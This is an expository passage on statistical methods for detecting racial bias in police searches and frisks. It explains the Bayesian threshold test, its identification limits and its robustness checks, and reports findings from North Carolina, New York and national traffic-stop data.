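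Ordinary police forces in the United States can't easily copy the method. Under the Supreme Court's *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), a search is ordinarily unreasonable unless officers have some suspicion of the individual, though the Court left border searches unaffected. The Court ruled unconstitutional the checkpoints where Indianapolis police stopped a predetermined number of cars to look for drugs. Police stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 55 drug arrests, and the city's lawyer told the Court that 4.7 percent of the drivers had narcotics. That figure is a minimum for the base rate. A dog walked around each car, but officers could search only with consent or specific suspicion, so they would have missed any drugs that neither they nor the dog noticed.

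The equivalent in lending is to approve a random sample of the applicants a bank would normally reject. The bank could lend to them on its usual terms and treat the extra defaults as the cost of the information. The repayment rate in this sample would estimate $m$ directly. Ordinary loan records don't contain such a sample. When Gaebler and Goel estimated applicants' risk from an online lender's data, for example, they could observe repayment only for people who had received loans.

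Random loans might still fail to expose a double standard. In the earlier example of a bank with thresholds of 80 percent for white applicants and 90 percent for Black applicants, the rejected Black applicants had an average repayment chance of 84 percent and the approved ones 94 percent, so the bank's threshold for them must be between those figures. The bank rejected no white applicants, so the averages show only that its threshold for them is no higher than 89 percent. A common threshold anywhere from 84 to 89 percent would be consistent with the averages for both groups.

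### Why more records of the same kind don't help

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision, which comes from observing only a sample, shrinks as the sample grows, but identification problems remain however large the sample becomes.

Police in Durham searched 15,382 Black drivers, enough to measure the hit rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, but the range of possible thresholds still runs from zero to 27 percent. Ten times as many stops would cut the standard error to about 0.1 points without narrowing that range. Sorting the stops by age, neighbourhood or reason for the stop wouldn't narrow it either, if each subgroup has its own threshold and its own risk distribution.

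A Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the unknowns, can hide the problem because it always produces an estimate. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that without extra constraints on their own model, the priors rather than the data would determine the estimates. The constraints they add link the risk distributions of different police departments.

Records become more informative when the risk distribution changes but the threshold stays the same. Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, applies this idea to officers in Nashville, Tennessee, who meet different mixes of drivers at different times of the day and week. Among white drivers stopped by the 50 officers who searched most often, the search rate ranged from about 4 percent on weekday mornings to about 27 percent on weekday nights. If an officer is equally willing to search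 at all times, one standard has to explain every pair of search and hit rates, which rules out many of the standards that could explain a single pair. Shea tests whether any one standard could fit an officer's searches of both white and minority drivers, and reports bias only if none could. Unlike the model used so far, Shea's allows an officer to search only some of the drivers at a given level of risk.

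Shea sharpens the test by also assuming that there are fewer drivers at each higher level of risk. Six of the 50 officers failed. At a 5 percent significance level, two or three would be expected to fail by chance even if none were biased, so the result is modest evidence that some of the six applied different standards. It also depends on the assumption that officers are no more inclined to search at night than in the morning, after accounting for the driver's age and sex, the reason for the stop and the neighbourhood.

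## How the threshold test infers hidden thresholds

Shea's test holds an officer's standard fixed while the mix of drivers changes. The threshold test, which Simoiu and colleagues developed, instead lets each police department apply a different threshold to each race but requires the risk distributions to follow a common pattern. This restriction leaves few enough unknowns for a Bayesian model to estimate the thresholds and risk distributions together from the search and hit rates.

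### From a single stop to two rates

The model describes what happens when an officer in department $d$ stops a driver of race $r$:

1. The officer weighs up the evidence and arrives at a success probability $p$. The model treats $p$ as a random draw from a beta distribution with mean $\phi_{rd}$ and total count $\lambda_{rd}$.
2. The officer searches the driver if $p$ is at least the threshold $t_{rd}$.
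3. If the officer searches, the search finds contraband with probability $p$.

Simoiu and colleagues explain that the random draw reflects which driver the officer happens to stop, and that the officer may judge every driver in a completely consistent way. Anything the officer noticed but the data omit, such as nervousness or a criminal record, becomes part of the spread of the distribution, so the analyst doesn't need a list of the officer's reasons.

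The records may cover millions of stops, but the model needs only the totals for each combination of race and department. If officers made $n_{rd}$ stops, the number of searches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n_{rd}$ tosses of a biased coin, with the search rate $s_{rd}$ as the chance of heads. The number of hits follows another binomial distribution, with one toss per search and the hit rate $h_{rd}$ as the chance of heads. Leaving out the subscripts, the two rates are

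$$s = A_t(\alpha, \beta), \qquad h = \phi\,\frac{A_t(\alpha+1,\, \beta)}{A_t(\alpha, \beta)}$$

where $A_t(\alpha,\beta)$ is the share of a beta curve that lies at or above $t$, with $\alpha = \phi\lambda$ and $\beta = (1-\phi)\lambda$.

The second formula is still the average success probability above the threshold, written in a form that a computer can evaluate. To calculate that average, we multiply the density by $r$, which turns $r^{\alpha-1}$ into $r^{\alpha}$ and gives another beta curve with $\alpha$ larger by one, scaled by $\phi$. For the red drivers in the earlier example, $\phi$ is 0.352 and the threshold is 30 percent. About 71 percent of their original curve lies above the threshold, and about 79 percent of the new curve does. The hit rate is therefore $0.352 \times 0.79 / 0.71$, or 39 percent.

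### The assumption that makes estimation possible

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns and only two observed rates. With 100 departments and 4 racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by building the mean and the total count of each distribution from a term for the race and a term for the department:

$$\phi_{rd} = \text{logit}^{-1}(\phi_r + \phi_d), \qquad \lambda_{rd} = \exp(\lambda_r + \lambda_d)$$

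The function $\text{logit}^{-1}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the logarithm of the odds into a probability. Adding a term to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the model assumes that the odds of carrying contraband differ between two races by the same factor in every department.

Suppose 10 percent of stopped drivers in group A and 20 percent in group B carry contraband in one department. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so group B's odds are 2.25 times as high. The model keeps this ratio the same in every department, so in a second department where group A's base rate is 20 percent, group B's must be 36 percent. The ratio between the groups' total counts is also constant, so if group B's total count is twice group A's in one department, it is twice group A's in all of them.

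The thresholds have no such rule, so one department may have a threshold of 15 percent for both groups while its neighbour has a threshold of 15 percent for one group and 5 percent for the other.

One more restriction is necessary because adding 1 to every race term and subtracting 1 from every department term would leave all the sums unchanged. The model therefore sets the largest department's terms to zero. With $D$ departments and $R$ races, this leaves $R$ race terms and $D-1$ department terms for the means, and the same number for the total counts. Including the thresholds, the number of parameters is

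$$2(D+R-1) + DR$$

and the number of observed rates is $2DR$. For 100 departments and 4 groups, the count is as follows:

| | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the risk distributions | 800 | 206 |
| Thresholds | 400 | 400 |
| Total parameters | 1,200 | 606 |
| Observed rates | 800 | 800 |

The restriction rules out most combinations of thresholds. If an analyst picks a threshold for one group in one department, the two observed rates determine that group's base rate and total count, as they did for the blue drivers. Doing this for all 400 pairs of group and department produces a table of base rates and a table of total counts. For most choices of thresholds, the ratios between groups in these tables would change from one department to the next. Requiring the ratios to stay constant imposes 594 conditions on the 400 thresholds.

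The method needs at least three groups. With two, there are $4D+2$ parameters but only $4D$ rates, so adding departments doesn't help. With three, the rates outnumber the parameters when there are at least five departments. An analyst comparing Black and white drivers therefore needs records for at least one other group, such as Hispanic drivers, whose search and hit rates affect the estimated thresholds for the other two.

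Having more rates than parameters doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the rates must also provide different information. If all 100 departments had identical search and hit rates, the data from 99 of them would add nothing. The same problem can arise when groups are too similar. Pierson and colleagues could not check a version of the test for pedestrian stops by comparing months instead of races, because pedestrians differ too little from month to month for the model to be identifiable.

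### Priors, pooling and sampling

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of an unknown are plausible before the analyst sees the data. For the race terms, Simoiu and colleagues use a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. This prior is weak on the log-odds scale, since it allows the share of a group carrying contraband in the largest department to be anywhere from about 2 to 98 percent.

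The department terms and the thresholds have hierarchical priors, which means that they come from bell curves whose centres and widths the model also estimates from the data. For example, the log-odds of the thresholds that departments apply to Hispanic drivers all come from one bell curve. If most departments have similar thresholds for Hispanic drivers, the estimated curve is narrow, and the model estimates an unusual threshold for a department only if that department's data strongly support it.

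A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the thresholds for one race centre on 10 percent across a state, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. In a small department, the data alone point to a threshold of 20 percent, with a standard error of 6 points. The best estimate is an average of the two figures, weighted by their precision:

$$\frac{3^2 \times 20 + 6^2 \times 10}{3^2 + 6^2} = 12 \text{ percent}$$

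If a large department's data also pointed to 20 percent, but with a standard error of 1 point, the estimate would be 19 percent. This pooling lets the test produce reasonable estimates for departments that stopped few drivers of some race.

Each race has its own bell curve of thresholds, so pooling pulls the estimate of a department's threshold for Black drivers towards the average for Black drivers, not towards the threshold for white drivers. But pooling also makes departments look more alike. When the test finds a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly every department, as it did in North Carolina, the results from each department aren't independent evidence.

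Bayes' rule gives each set of parameter values a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed searches and hits under those values. Calculating this for every set is impossible, because with more than 600 parameters, a grid of just ten values for each would have more than $10^{600}$ points.

Simoiu and colleagues instead sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models. The sampler moves from one set of values to another and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves towards other plausible values, which is much faster than moving at random. Simoiu and colleagues ran the sampler five times in parallel, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run, or chain, as a warm-up and kept the next 2,500.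 They checked that the chains had settled on the same region with a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them.

Every draw contains a complete set of thresholds, so the analyst can calculate any quantity of interest in each draw and see how it varies. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of the draws is the 95 percent credible interval. For a statewide threshold for race $r$, Simoiu and colleagues average over the departments:

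$$t_r = \frac{\sum_d t_{rd}\, n_d}{\sum_d n_d}$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of stops of drivers of all races in department $d$. Because the weights are the same for every race, a gap between two statewide thresholds can't arise merely because police stop one race more often in departments that search readily.

The credible interval shows how far the thresholds could vary if the model's assumed pattern is right, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the pattern is wrong.

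### A faster version

Fitting the original model is slow because at every step the sampler has to compute the share of a beta curve above the threshold and the slope of that share, and neither has a simple formula. Pierson and colleagues replaced the beta curves with discriminant distributions, the family described earlier that starts from a bell-curve signal.

A discriminant distribution has two parameters, the base rate $\phi$ and the distance $\delta$ between the centres of the signal curves for innocent and guilty people, measured in standard deviations. With the innocent curve centred on zero, Bayes' rule converts a signal $x$ into a probability of guilt:

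$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,\exp(-\delta x + \delta^2/2)}$$

The two bell curves must have the same width. If the guilty curve were wider, an unusually low signal could also point to guilt, and a threshold on the probability would no longer match a single cutoff on the signal. With equal widths, a higher signal always means a higher probability. Searching everyone whose probability is at least $t$ is then the same as searching everyone whose signal is at least $x_t = g^{-1}(t)$. If $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve above $x$, the search and hit rates are

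$$s = (1-\phi)\,\bar\Phi(x_t) + \phi\,\bar\Phi(x_t - \delta)$$

$$h = \frac{\phi\,\bar\Phi(x_t - \delta)}{s}$$

The first formula adds the innocent and guilty people whom officers search, and the second divides the guilty ones by that total. For example, suppose officers stop 1,000 drivers, 200 of whom carry contraband, $\delta$ is 2 and the threshold is 20 percent. The cutoff is then a signal of 1, halfway between the two centres. About 84 percent of the carriers and 16 percent of the other drivers have a signal above it, so officers search 168 carriers and 127 others. The search rate is 29.5 percent and the hit rate is 57 percent.

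The chance that a randomly chosen carrier gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen non-carrier depends only on the distance $\delta$. It equals $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The chance is 92 percent when $\delta$ is 2 and 50 percent when $\delta$ is 0.

Pierson and colleagues compared the two versions on officers' decisions to frisk pedestrians in New York City, using records of 2.7 million stops. With five chains of 5,000 iterations each, the beta version took 5,977 seconds (about 100 minutes) and the discriminant version took 42 seconds. Most of the gain came from the calculation at each step of the sampler, which was about 53 times faster. The discriminant version also needed fewer steps per draw, and fewer draws to get the same amount of independent information. A common shortcut, which approximates the posterior without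 sampling from it, fitted the beta version in 44 seconds, but it matched the observed frisk rates less closely and its estimates changed noticeably from run to run.

Speed matters because a careful analyst fits the model many times, to different subsets of the data and under different assumptions. Pierson and colleagues ran the test nearly 100 times for their paper. This took less than a day with the new version and would have taken about two months of continuous computation with the beta version. The beta version's slowness had also limited how widely researchers could pool data. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) fitted the model to each state separately and used at most 100 locations per state. The new version can fit 22 million stops from the whole country at once in 30 minutes.

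Researchers have also adapted the model to records that don't list the people the decision maker passed over. For decisions to stop pedestrians in New York, the faster version uses census figures for each precinct's racial mix and assumes that officers are equally likely to meet any resident. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, treats a positive test as the success and each county's population as the pool of potential patients. Tests can outnumber residents because one person can take several. Pierson therefore models the number of tests with a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit, instead of a binomial distribution. In this setting a higher threshold disadvantages a group, because its members get tested only when they are more likely to be infected.

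### How much the answer depends on the form of the model

Gaebler and Goel object that the method "is sensitive to the exact model form" and that the data alone do not identify its estimates. Goel himself helped develop both the original threshold test and the faster version. The two scenarios with identical rates showed that different thresholds can fit the same data, so any single estimate depends partly on the assumed curves, the race-plus-department pattern and the priors.

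Suppose that officers in one department search 4 percent of the drivers they stop from some group and find contraband in 30 percent of those searches, which is close to the averages for the 100 North Carolina departments. Under the discriminant formulas, each row of the next table reproduces both rates.

| Base rate | Distance $\delta$ | Chance that a carrier gives a stronger signal than a non-carrier | Threshold |
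|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.2 | 94 percent | 11 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.2 | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.7 | 69 percent | 24 percent |

The department's records for this group aren't enough to determine which row is right. To distinguish between the rows, the model uses the race term, estimated from all the departments, and the department term, estimated from all the races. If these terms imply a base rate of 5 percent and a distance of 1.2, the estimated threshold is 20 percent.

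Suppose this department is an exception, and its drivers from this group have a base rate of 2 percent but are much easier to judge, with a distance of 2.2. The true threshold is 11 percent. The model's estimate is still about 20 percent, because its estimates reproduce the search and hit rates exactly. If the department's threshold for white drivers is 15 percent, the test would indicate that officers search white drivers on weaker evidence, when the reverse is true. Comparing the model's predicted rates with the observed ones would not reveal the error.

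Other departures from the pattern are easier to notice. Suppose the true base rate is 5 percent and the true distance is 1.2, but the race and department terms imply a base rate of 2 percent with the same distance. To match the search rate of 4 percent, the model would have to predict a hit rate of about 13 percent, when the recorded rate is 30 percent. An analyst who checked the fit would see the discrepancy. A good fit is therefore some evidence for the model, but it can't rule out exceptions in which the base rate and the distance both differ from the pattern but happen to produce the same search and hit rates.

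One reason to expect exceptions is that the model describes only the drivers whom officers stop, so a department's choice of whom to stop affects its base rates. If one department stops Black drivers on slight pretexts and its neighbour doesn't, a smaller share of its stopped Black drivers will be carrying contraband, and the gap between Black and white drivers will differ between the two departments. Gaebler and Goel suggest that discriminatory stops are the likely reason stopped white people had the higher base rate in one set of data on pedestrians. Another reason is that officers' ability to read drivers may vary. Officers in a department with many Spanish speakers might judge Hispanic drivers more accurately than officers elsewhere, which would change the spread for that group in that department alone.

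When the race-plus-department pattern fails, much of the error ends up in the threshold estimates, because only the thresholds can vary freely for each race in each department. If the failures are unrelated, the errors may partly cancel in a statewide average, though the estimates for single departments will still be wrong. If the failures share a cause, such as discriminatory stops in the departments that make the most stops, the statewide average can be wrong too.

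Simoiu and colleagues adopt the pattern because the model needs more structure, and they defend their results mainly by varying other parts of the model. Their main findings did not change when they doubled the width of the bell-curve priors, and the fitted model closely reproduced the observed rates. The faster version provides some evidence about the shape of the curves. On the New York data, its thresholds correlated at 0.95 with those from the beta version, and both versions indicated discrimination against Black and Hispanic pedestrians. Pierson and colleagues treat this agreement as a robustness check because the two versions assume different distributions.

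The agreement is a limited test. Both families are smooth curves with two parameters, and Pierson and colleagues show that discriminant distributions can approximate beta distributions moderately well over a wide range. An error that doubled every threshold would also leave the correlation unchanged. Most importantly, both versions build their distributions from race and department terms, so both would be affected if the true distributions didn't follow that pattern.

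An analyst can partly loosen the pattern by fitting groups of departments separately. Splitting the 100 departments into ten regions of ten would give each region its own race terms, for a total of 660 parameters, still fewer than the 800 observed rates. In the national study, Pierson and colleagues let the race terms differ between states by fitting each state separately. For Colorado and Washington, they also added terms that let each race's risk distribution and thresholds shift after marijuana was legalised. Smaller fits have less data for each estimate, so they depend more on the priors. Giving every race its own terms in every department would bring back the original 1,200 unknowns.

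## What threshold tests found in police data, and how they were checked

Estimating thresholds from patterns across race and department requires comparable records from many departments. Simoiu and colleagues used a public records request to obtain data on 9.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. They excluded the state patrol, which made 47 percent of the stops but only 12 percent of the searches, and kept the 100 largest local departments, leaving 4.5 million stops.

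### Searches by 100 North Carolina departments

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1 percent | 32 percent | 15 percent | 14 to 16 percent |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent | 3 to 10 percent |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1 percent | 19 percent | 6 percent | 5 to 8 percent |
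| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7 percent | 26 percent | 13 percent | 11 to 16 percent |

The outcome test on these figures indicates discrimination against all three minority groups, because searches of white drivers succeeded most often. The threshold test changes the result for Asian and Black drivers. Asian drivers had a hit rate 6 points below that of white drivers, but their estimated threshold is only 2 points lower and the intervals overlap, so the test shows no clear double standard. Black drivers had a hit rate only 3 points lower, but their estimated threshold is less than half that of white drivers. In the fitted model, a small share of Black drivers had a high chance of carrying contraband, which kept the hit rate up even though officers also searched many Black drivers on slight suspicion.

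The benchmark and outcome tests both indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, but they disagreed in 42. Simoiu and colleagues got clearer results from the threshold test, which produced lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

The interval for Black drivers is the widest in the table, although officers searched about 85 times as many Black drivers as Asian drivers. Its width therefore can't come mainly from a shortage of records. The rates for Black drivers seem compatible with a fairly wide range of thresholds, even with the pattern the model imposes.

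### Raleigh, where the tests disagree

Raleigh's police department made the second-largest number of stops in the data. Its officers searched 4 percent of the Black drivers they stopped and 2 percent of the white drivers, which suggests discrimination against Black drivers. But they found contraband in 16 percent of searches of Black drivers and 13 percent of searches of white drivers, which suggests discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test supports the first reading, estimating search thresholds of 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers. In the fitted model, the share of drivers with more than a 20 percent chance of carrying contraband is four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers. Searches of Black drivers can therefore succeed more often despite the lower threshold.

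Raleigh's records are also compatible with other answers. With a suitable distance $\delta$ for each group, every row of the next table reproduces the search and hit rates given above for both races under the discriminant formulas.

| Base rate, Black drivers | Base rate, white drivers | Threshold, Black drivers | Threshold, white drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent | 9 percent |
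| 2 percent | 2 percent | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent | 7 percent |

Officers hold Black drivers to a lower threshold in the top row, to the same threshold in the middle row and to a higher one in the bottom row. The rows differ by about one percentage point in base rates, which nobody has measured. The model uses estimates from the other 99 departments to choose between such possibilities.

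Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know which test better describes Raleigh, but they give three reasons for preferring the threshold test. One is that all three tests indicate discrimination against Hispanic drivers, whom officers searched more often than white drivers but found with contraband less often (11 percent of searches). The benchmark and threshold tests also indicate discrimination against Black drivers, while the outcome test doesn't. This agreement is weak evidence for the threshold test, because that test isn't independent of the benchmark test, which uses the same search rates, and because officers may not treat Black and Hispanic drivers alike.

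They also point out that the outcome test implies substantial bias against white drivers, which conflicts with earlier research on traffic stops. This conflict is a fair reason to doubt the outcome test, but it isn't evidence for thresholds of 6 and 9 percent over equal thresholds. The argument also uses prior beliefs about discrimination to choose the test for measuring it.

Their best reason comes from information that the model doesn't use. In Raleigh, searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as likely in stops of Black drivers, and such searches found contraband 52 percent of the time. Black drivers may therefore have carried contraband in plain view more often, which would explain the heavier tail.

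This explanation accounts for the higher hit rate among Black drivers, but it doesn't show that they faced a lower search threshold. Suppose that plain-view searches made up 13 percent of the searches of white drivers and 20 percent of the searches of Black drivers, and that all other searches succeeded 7 percent of the time for both races. The overall hit rates would be 13 and 16 percent, as in the records. The apparent bias against white drivers would disappear, but the equal success rate of the remaining searches would not by itself be a sign of bias against Black drivers.

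### Pedestrian stops in New York

New York's "stop-and-frisk" records cover both the decision to stop a pedestrian and the decision to frisk that person by patting down the outer clothing for a weapon. According to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the police carried out these stops with racial animus. Pierson and colleagues applied their faster threshold test to both decisions, using the 2.7 million stops from 2008 to 2012 and treating each precinct as a separate location.

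The estimated thresholds for frisks were consistently lower for Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white pedestrians in the same precinct. To analyze stops, the researchers used the roughly 723,000 in which officers said they suspected a weapon, and counted a stop as successful if officers found one.

The model assumed that officers were equally likely to meet any resident of a precinct. Pierson and colleagues checked this assumption by refitting the model with the white share of people on the street set anywhere from half to double the census figure. The estimated threshold, meaning the chance of carrying a weapon above which officers would stop someone, stayed between 5.7 and 6.1 percent for white pedestrians, between 0.8 and 1.2 percent for Black pedestrians, and between 1.8 and 2.1 percent for Hispanic pedestrians.

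The estimates barely moved because changing the assumed street population doesn't change the recorded hit rates, which were much higher for white pedestrians. The check tests only that assumption, so it doesn't show how far the thresholds would move if the risk distributions had a different form.

### Traffic stops across the country

The final version of the national study, which Pierson and colleagues published in 2020, covers about 95 million stops from 2011 to 2018 by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. Only eight of the patrols and six of the city departments had adequate data on locations, searches and contraband for the threshold test. The researchers fitted one model to the patrols and another to the cities. Each model let the race terms vary by state or city, and used data only from counties or police districts with at least 50 searches of each racial group.

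| Agencies | Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight state patrols | White | 1.9 percent | 32.0 percent | 20.9 percent |
| | Black | 4.3 percent | 29.4 percent | 16.0 percent |
| | Hispanic | 4.1 percent | 24.3 percent | 13.9 percent |
| Six city departments | White | 3.9 percent | 18.2 percent | 10.0 percent |
| | Black | 9.5 percent | 13.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
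| | Hispanic | 7.2 percent | 11.0 percent | 4.6 percent |

The 95 percent credible intervals for the differences in thresholds between white and minority drivers all exclude zero. Between white and Black drivers, for example, the interval runs from 3.1 to 6.5 points for the state patrols and from 4.0 to 6.1 points for the cities. The averages give each state or city equal weight, so a large agency such as the Texas patrol doesn't dominate them.

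In these averages, the benchmark, outcome and threshold tests agree in direction. The threshold test differs most from the outcome test for Black drivers stopped by state patrols. Their hit rate was only 2.6 percentage points below that of white drivers, but their estimated threshold was 4.9 points lower.

In the 2017 working paper, Pierson and colleagues estimated nearly the same thresholds using beta curves, fitting each of nine states separately and weighting locations by their number of stops. Their estimates were 20 percent for white drivers, 16 percent for Black drivers and 14 percent for Hispanic drivers. This shows that the size of the estimates didn't depend heavily on the choice between beta and discriminant curves, but it is not a replication in new places, because much of the data overlaps.

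### Which kinds of search to count

North Carolina's records distinguish five legal reasons for a search: probable cause to believe that the driver has contraband, reasonable suspicion (a weaker standard that allows a frisk for weapons), the driver's consent, an arrest, and a warrant. Researchers disagree about which of these searches belong in a test for discrimination.

Consent searches are the most disputed. Simoiu and colleagues report that Engel and Tillyer (2008) would exclude them because the result depends on the driver's decision as well as the officer's, whereas Maclin (2008) would include them because they give officers almost unlimited discretion. Records show a driver's refusal as a decision not to search, so if white drivers refuse more often, officers will seem more reluctant to search them. But excluding consent searches would remove a practice with large racial disparities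 from the analysis. In seven states with reliable data, the 2017 working paper found that the odds of a consent search were 2.2 times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers, and 1.9 times as high for Hispanic drivers, after adjusting for age, sex, place and time.

Searches after an arrest raise a different problem. Officers often make them as a matter of policy, so the threshold may be close to zero whatever the driver's race. If police arrest a larger share of the Black drivers they stop, these searches will lower the average threshold for Black drivers even though officers exercised no discretion in making them. For this reason, the 2020 national study excluded searches after an arrest and other mandatory searches where the data allowed.

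Simoiu and colleagues counted every type of search in their main analysis and then tried narrower definitions. Their substantive results did not change when they kept only probable-cause searches, frisks and consent searches, as Hetey and colleagues (2016) recommend. In the strictest version, they kept only probable-cause searches, except those that officers attributed to "other official info", a label that may cover searches of people on probation.

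The strict version gave thresholds of 40 percent for white drivers, 38 percent for Asian drivers, 21 percent for Hispanic drivers and 8 percent for Black drivers. Thresholds were still much higher for white and Asian drivers, so frisks, arrests or probation searches are unlikely to explain the original gap.

The sizes of these increases are harder to accept. Simoiu and colleagues expected thresholds to rise, because probable cause is a demanding standard. The threshold rose by 25 percentage points for white drivers but by only 1 for Black drivers. Officers may have claimed probable cause to search Black drivers with an 8 percent chance of carrying contraband. Or the model may have wrongly estimated a difference in risk distributions as a difference in thresholds.

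The narrower definition also creates a problem because it counts drivers whom officers searched by consent as not searched. The model therefore treats their chance of carrying contraband as below the threshold, though some may have been well above it. If consent searches and frisks make up different shares of the searches of each race, this error will affect the races differently.

### Whether the model reproduces the recorded rates

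After fitting the model, researchers compare the search and hit rates it predicts with the recorded rates. In North Carolina, the typical error (the root mean square, weighted by the number of stops) was 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 points for hit rates. For New York frisks, the corresponding errors were 0.05 and 2.5 points.

The close match for search rates is weak evidence for the model, because each race in each department has its own threshold, which can be adjusted until the predicted search rate is right. The hit rates are a better test, because in North Carolina the model has to fit 400 of them with its other 206 parameters. An error of 2.9 points is about what chance would produce in a group of 250 searches, so the pattern of race and department terms isn't obviously wrong. Still, the error is as large as the statewide gap in hit rates between white and Black drivers.

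This check can detect a risk distribution that cannot produce the recorded rates, but it cannot distinguish between distributions that produce the same rates with different thresholds. All three rows of the Raleigh table would pass it perfectly, although they differ on which drivers officers treated worse. A good fit is therefore necessary for trusting the thresholds, but it isn't evidence for one set of thresholds over another that fits equally well.

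### Thresholds that vary from stop to stop

The model gives each department one threshold per race, but officers may have different standards, and any officer may misjudge a driver. Shea avoids this simplification by analysing officers one at a time, which requires many searches by each officer. Simoiu and colleagues tested how much the simplification matters by generating artificial stops from their fitted model, with a threshold that varied at random from one stop to the next, and fitting the standard model to these stops.

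The estimates were fairly stable when the thresholds varied with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and the gap separating white and Asian drivers from Black and Hispanic drivers persisted. That is a lot of variation, since lowering the threshold for Black drivers by 5 points in every department would more than triple their search rate.

Pierson and colleagues ran a similar check on New York frisks, adding the noise to the log-odds of the threshold. The estimated thresholds fell steadily as the noise increased but remained lower for minority pedestrians than for white pedestrians. If New York officers' thresholds vary this much, the model underestimates their average thresholds.

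Both checks used the same amount of noise for every race. They show that such noise wouldn't hide a real gap, but they don't rule out a false gap caused by noise that differs between races. Because noise pushed the New York estimates down, a group that officers judge more erratically could get a lower estimated threshold even if its average threshold were the same as other groups'.

### Separate fits by year, hour, age and gender

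A pooled analysis can also go wrong if thresholds depend on something correlated with race. Suppose officers search on weaker suspicion at night, and Black drivers make up a larger share of stops at night than during the day. Black drivers would then face a lower average threshold even if officers treated all drivers alike at any hour.

To check whether factors such as time of day explained the gap in thresholds, Simoiu and colleagues fitted the model separately by year, part of the day, age group and gender. The thresholds varied between these subsets but were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in every one. Pierson and colleagues found the same in New York. If time of day had produced the whole gap, the gap should have disappeared when the model was fitted separately to each part of the day.

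These fits divide the data by one factor at a time, so they could miss a combination, such as young men stopped at night. They also can't account for anything missing from the records, including the suspected offence, which may affect how much suspicion officers require. An error in the form of the model could also recur in every subset. Agreement among the subsets is therefore evidence against particular alternative explanations, but the subsets don't independently confirm the result.

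### Placebo groups

A placebo test replaces race with a grouping that shouldn't affect an officer's standard. Simoiu and colleagues grouped North Carolina drivers by day of the week and by season. The estimated thresholds were similar across days, with largely overlapping intervals, and differed only slightly across seasons. Pierson and colleagues got similar results when they grouped New York frisks by day and by month.

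A failure would have shown that the model finds double standards where none exist, but the test is easy to pass. Drivers stopped on Tuesday probably resemble those stopped on Wednesday, and if two groups have nearly the same search and hit rates, almost any method, including the simple outcome test, will find nearly the same threshold for both. A harder placebo would use groups that differ in risk but that officers are known to judge by one standard.

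*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) comes closer to testing the inferred risk distributions. It used stops that New York officers made at times of the evening that are light for part of the year and dark for the rest. Darkness makes race harder to see from a distance, but it shouldn't greatly change how likely people on the street are to carry weapons. Of the 723,553 stops for suspected weapons, 146,491 met the study's conditions.

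Fitting the standard threshold test separately to the daylight and darkness stops produced very different estimated risk distributions for the same racial group. Some of the difference could be real, since dark evenings come mostly in winter and the people on the street may differ by season. But it could also mean that the model's risk estimates are unstable, and an error in the risk distribution generally leads to an error in the threshold.

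Yuan and Ye therefore built a version that requires each group's risk distribution to be the same in daylight and darkness, and every threshold to be at least as low in darkness as in daylight. As in the original analysis, the estimated thresholds were higher for white pedestrians than for minority pedestrians.

Their rule about darkness is a strong assumption. It doesn't necessarily make the thresholds of different races more alike at night, although they argue that it does. If thresholds of 10 and 9 percent fell to 9 and 5 percent, both would be lower but the gap would be wider. In simulations, the new model identified more of the biased precincts than the standard test, but its estimates of the thresholds were less accurate. Every simulated precinct had a double standard, so the simulations couldn't show how often either model indicates one where none exists.

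### The order of the groups and the size of the gaps

The main estimates can now be compared:

| Data | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, all searches | 15 percent | 7 percent | 6 percent |
| North Carolina, probable cause only | 40 percent | 8 percent | 21 percent |
| Nine state patrols, 2017 | 20 percent | 16 percent | 14 percent |
| Eight state patrols, 2020 | 20.9 percent | 16.0 percent | 13.9 percent |
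| Six city departments, 2020 | 10.0 percent | 5.0 percent | 4.6 percent |
| New York, decisions to stop | 5.7 to 6.1 percent | 0.8 to 1.2 percent | 1.8 to 2.1 percent |

In every row, officers' estimated thresholds are lower for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, but which of those two groups has the lower threshold varies. In North Carolina, the threshold for Hispanic drivers is slightly lower than for Black drivers when the analysis includes all searches, and much higher when it includes only probable-cause searches. The data therefore don't support a full ranking.

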